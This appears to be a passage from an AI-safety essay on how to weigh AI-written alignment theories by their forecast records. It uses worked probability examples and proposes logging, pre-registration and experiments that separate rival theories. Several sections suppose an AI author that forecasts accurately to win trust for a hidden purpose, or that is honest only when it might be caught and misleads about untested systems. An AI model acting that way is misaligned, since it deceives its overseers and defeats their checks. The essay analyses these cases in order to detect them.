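As an illustration, suppose an AI system writes 1,000 worthless theories, and each makes ten yes-or-no forecasts that are no better than coin tosses. Any one theory has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does so is

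1 − (1,023 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

With 1,601 theories, as many as the methods in Chen and colleagues' study, it would be 79%.

Suppose a reader sees only the successful theory. She thinks one in ten of this author's theories is sound, and that sound theories always forecast correctly. Ten successes then raise her confidence in the theory from 10% to 99%. If she saw all 1,000 records, she would realize her 10% starting figure was too high, because it implies about 100 perfect records and there was only one. If the author produces about one sound theory in 1,000, the successful theory has only about a 51% chance of being sound.

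So she needs to know about the discarded theories because they show how often the author is right. She can also ask for more forecasts from the successful theory. If it is worthless, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right.

The 62% figure holds only if the theories succeed or fail independently. Theories from one AI system will probably share assumptions, so their forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, all 1,000 theories make the same ten forecasts. The chance of any perfect record then falls to 1 in 1,024, but if the forecasts succeed, the 1,000 perfect records provide no more evidence than one would. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which an AI system might write ten papers that each give evidence that its successor is safe. If all ten relied on the same doubtful assumption, a reader who treated them as independent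 would be far too confident.

### Rival theories that agree about the present

A complete log and enough forecasts can account for luck, but they do not help when a theory is right about current AI systems and wrong about later ones.

For a second illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a theory is true of both present and future systems, a 40% chance that it is true only of present ones, and a 50% chance that it is worthless and forecasts by chance. If it is true of present systems, it gets each forecast about them right 95% of the time, whether or not it is also true of future ones. After ten successes, the probability that it is true of both is

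(0.10 × 0.95¹⁰) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.40 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.50 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 20%

| Successes in a row | True of present and future systems | True only of present systems | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 19.2% | 76.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 80.0% | under 0.001% |

The successes all but rule out that the theory is worthless. But if it isn't worthless, each success is equally likely whether or not it holds for future systems, so those two possibilities keep their starting ratio of 1 to 4. More successes of the same kind can't raise the probability that the theory holds for future systems above 20%. Someone who started with the 10% and the 40% swapped would have reached 80% after the same successes.

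Researchers who disagree about how hard alignment will be often make the same predictions about current AI systems. Pessimists tend to think that current training methods will fail once AI systems can make long-range plans, understand their own situation and deceive people without being caught. Optimists tend to think that models pick up decent values from human writing, and that training extends those values to new situations roughly as people would expect. Both sides can expect today's chatbots to be helpful and mostly honest, so seeing that behavior does little to settle the disagreement.

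*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that the traditional, pessimistic theories are about powerful agents that model the world and pursue goals as people do, but with inhuman values and far more processing power, while the newer theories are about whatever systems current training methods produce. According to the essay, treating these as the same kind of system requires a strong claim about how intelligence works, and there is little evidence for it. That seems right, but saying they are so different that nothing learned about one applies to the other is also a strong claim.

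The two sides can even disagree about which experiments are relevant. Machine learning researchers were once divided over whether larger models would cope better or worse with unfamiliar inputs. They coped better. Some alignment researchers thought this was informative, since many experts had expected the opposite. Others thought neither result would have mattered, because any AI system powerful enough to be dangerous would have to cope well with unfamiliar situations. They worried that its good behavior might not carry over to those situations along with its abilities.

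Optimists complain that a theory that makes no claims about existing systems cannot be tested until it is too late. They also argue, correctly, that a theory that makes definite, correct forecasts deserves more credit than one compatible with whatever happens. If an experiment has four possible outcomes, and one theory gave 70% probability to the outcome that occurred while another gave 25% to each, the likelihood ratio favors the first theory by a factor of 2.8.

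But a pessimist can accept the optimist's whole account of present systems and add only that it will stop being true at some later stage. This theory forecasts every current experiment exactly as well as the optimist's. An arbitrary addition, like a claim that gravity will weaken next year, would deserve a tiny initial probability, but the pessimist has a reason for this one, which is that a system able to deceive people without being caught is in a new position. We have to judge how good that reason is by argument, because forecasts that both theories make cannot settle it.

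### An author that forecasts well in order to be trusted

The same difficulty arises in judging the AI system that wrote the theory. It might forecast accurately because it is honestly trying to find the truth, or because it wants people to rely on it later. If it is skilled enough, its forecasts will be equally good in both cases, so their accuracy is no evidence of which motive it has.

Suppose we give a 50% chance that an AI author is skilled and honest, a 10% chance that it is skilled and seeking trust for some hidden purpose, and a 40% chance that it is unskilled. A long run of correct forecasts rules out the last possibility. The chance that the author is honest then rises to about 83%, but the chance that it has a hidden purpose also rises, to about 17%.

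The possibility that an author has a hidden purpose also weakens the inference from its record to its untested claims. Maher's argument lets us trust the eleventh call if the subject makes it in the same way as the first ten. An author with a hidden purpose might treat untested claims differently, writing a theory that is accurate wherever people can check and misleading about systems that nobody has built yet. Its correct forecasts would show that it understands how AI systems work, but it could use that understanding to mislead people as well as to inform them.

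Researchers might be able to distinguish the two kinds of author by comparing the accuracy of forecasts that the author had no reason to think anyone would score with that of forecasts it knew would count. An author that only wants to be trusted has less reason to be accurate when it believes that nobody will check. But a clever author might suspect the test, and then the results would again be the same for both kinds of author.

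Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even without deliberate sabotage. People train AI systems partly by rewarding work that human reviewers approve of, so any remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Even an honest AI could therefore write a theory that is accurate only where people can check it.

### Forecasts that can separate the rivals

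The 20% limit applies only to forecasts that the rival theories share. Theories that make different predictions about future systems may also predict different results for some experiment that researchers can run now.

Suppose an AI writes a theory that training a model to give honest answers makes it honest in general, while a rival theory is that the training makes it honest only when it might be caught lying. Both theories imply honest answers in an ordinary test, where the model could easily be caught. But researchers can also give an existing model good reason to believe that nobody could discover a lie. The AI's theory implies that the model will still be honest, and the rival theory implies that it probably won't.

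If the theory gives honesty a probability of 95% in this experiment and the rival gives it 10%, an honest answer has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. In the earlier illustration, that would raise the probability that the theory is true of future systems from 20% to about 70%. A single correct forecast on which the rivals disagree would therefore raise it more than any number of forecasts on which they agree. If the rival made no definite claim and gave honesty 50%, the probability would rise only to about 32%.

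Such an experiment works only if the model believes that nobody can check. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and a model that suspected a test would answer honestly under either theory. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to notice a test, since a model might behave better just because it had noticed.

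Another approach is to forecast across a large change among existing models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the alignment failures of one generation of models from what people knew about the previous generation. Similarly, a theory's author could finalize the theory using one generation, then forecast how the next will behave before anyone has trained it. The author could practice on past generations, but an AI author may already have read how they behaved.

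AI agents developed a method on small open models, but it made no clear difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. A theory that had forecast this result would have earned much more credit than one that forecast another success on small models, because most people who had seen the earlier scores would have expected the method to work there too.

Even so, a correct forecast across one change in AI models tests a theory only against rivals that predict different behavior after that change. A theory might hold for the next four generations of models and fail in the fifth, when models first become able to deceive people undetected. A success is therefore stronger evidence when the change closely resembles the one people are worried about. If a theory holds for both a small chatbot and a large one, but neither could get away with a lie, it has passed only a weak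 test.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on alignment, close to the released version's 72%. This resembles the situation people care about, in which a weaker system helps align its successor. But the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index, at 156 and 158. The 65% is also an accommodation, because Sonnet 5 had optimized its solutions for the same Petri audit that produced the score.

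Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting alignment experiments will carry over to forecasting whether a system will secretly work against its developers once they deploy it. A forecaster that practices on honesty tests learns how models behave in those tests, which may not help if the tests don't measure honesty reliably. Nobody can safely check the forecast by deploying a dangerous system. This is a good reason for caution, though it applies less to a theory that has already forecast correctly across several very different kinds of test.

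### What makes a forecast informative

Using a forecast to judge an AI-written theory requires estimating how probable the outcome was if the theory is true and how probable it was if a rival theory is true.

**The author must fix and date the forecast in advance.** An author who can decide afterwards what the theory implied can match it to almost any result, so a match is just as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. The forecast should state how probable each outcome is and how the experimenters will measure it. It must be dated before the experiment, since an author may learn of a result before anyone publishes it. The system that froze the agents' papers before training could also freeze their forecasts with very little extra work.

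Someone must log every theory, including those that failed, those their author abandoned before testing, and any repeated attempts. Without this log, nobody can tell a theory that was likely to succeed from one of 1,000 that succeeded by luck. The log must also show when an author revised a theory, because only forecasts made after the revision can count as predictions of the revised theory.

**Others must measure the outcome.** They should not depend on the author, and preferably should not know the forecast. They also need a test that could expose a failure. In the online version of Chen and colleagues' study, a method usually failed the check on general abilities only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell with every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Ten falls in a row are unlikely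 to be chance, yet a forecast that these methods would leave the models' abilities intact would have counted as correct all ten times.

**Rivals must record their own forecasts.** Otherwise, nobody can tell afterwards whether they expected the same result. One alignment researcher used an optimistic theory to predict that adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity could steer its behavior, and experiments confirmed this. The researcher later recalled that a pessimistic colleague had expected the opposite. If so, the result helps separate their theories, but the two had compared expectations in conversation, so other people must rely on the researcher's memory. Rivals should also write the forecasts themselves, because an AI could make its own theory look good by attributing foolish forecasts to them.

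Once both sides have written down their probabilities, anyone can calculate before the experiment how much each result should shift the odds between their theories. Suppose one theory gives a result a 90% chance and its rival gives it 30%. If the result occurs, the odds on the theory against its rival triple. If it does not, they fall to one seventh of what they were, because the theory gave that outcome a 10% chance and the rival gave it 70%. If both theories give the result a 90% chance, the experiment cannot help anyone choose between them.
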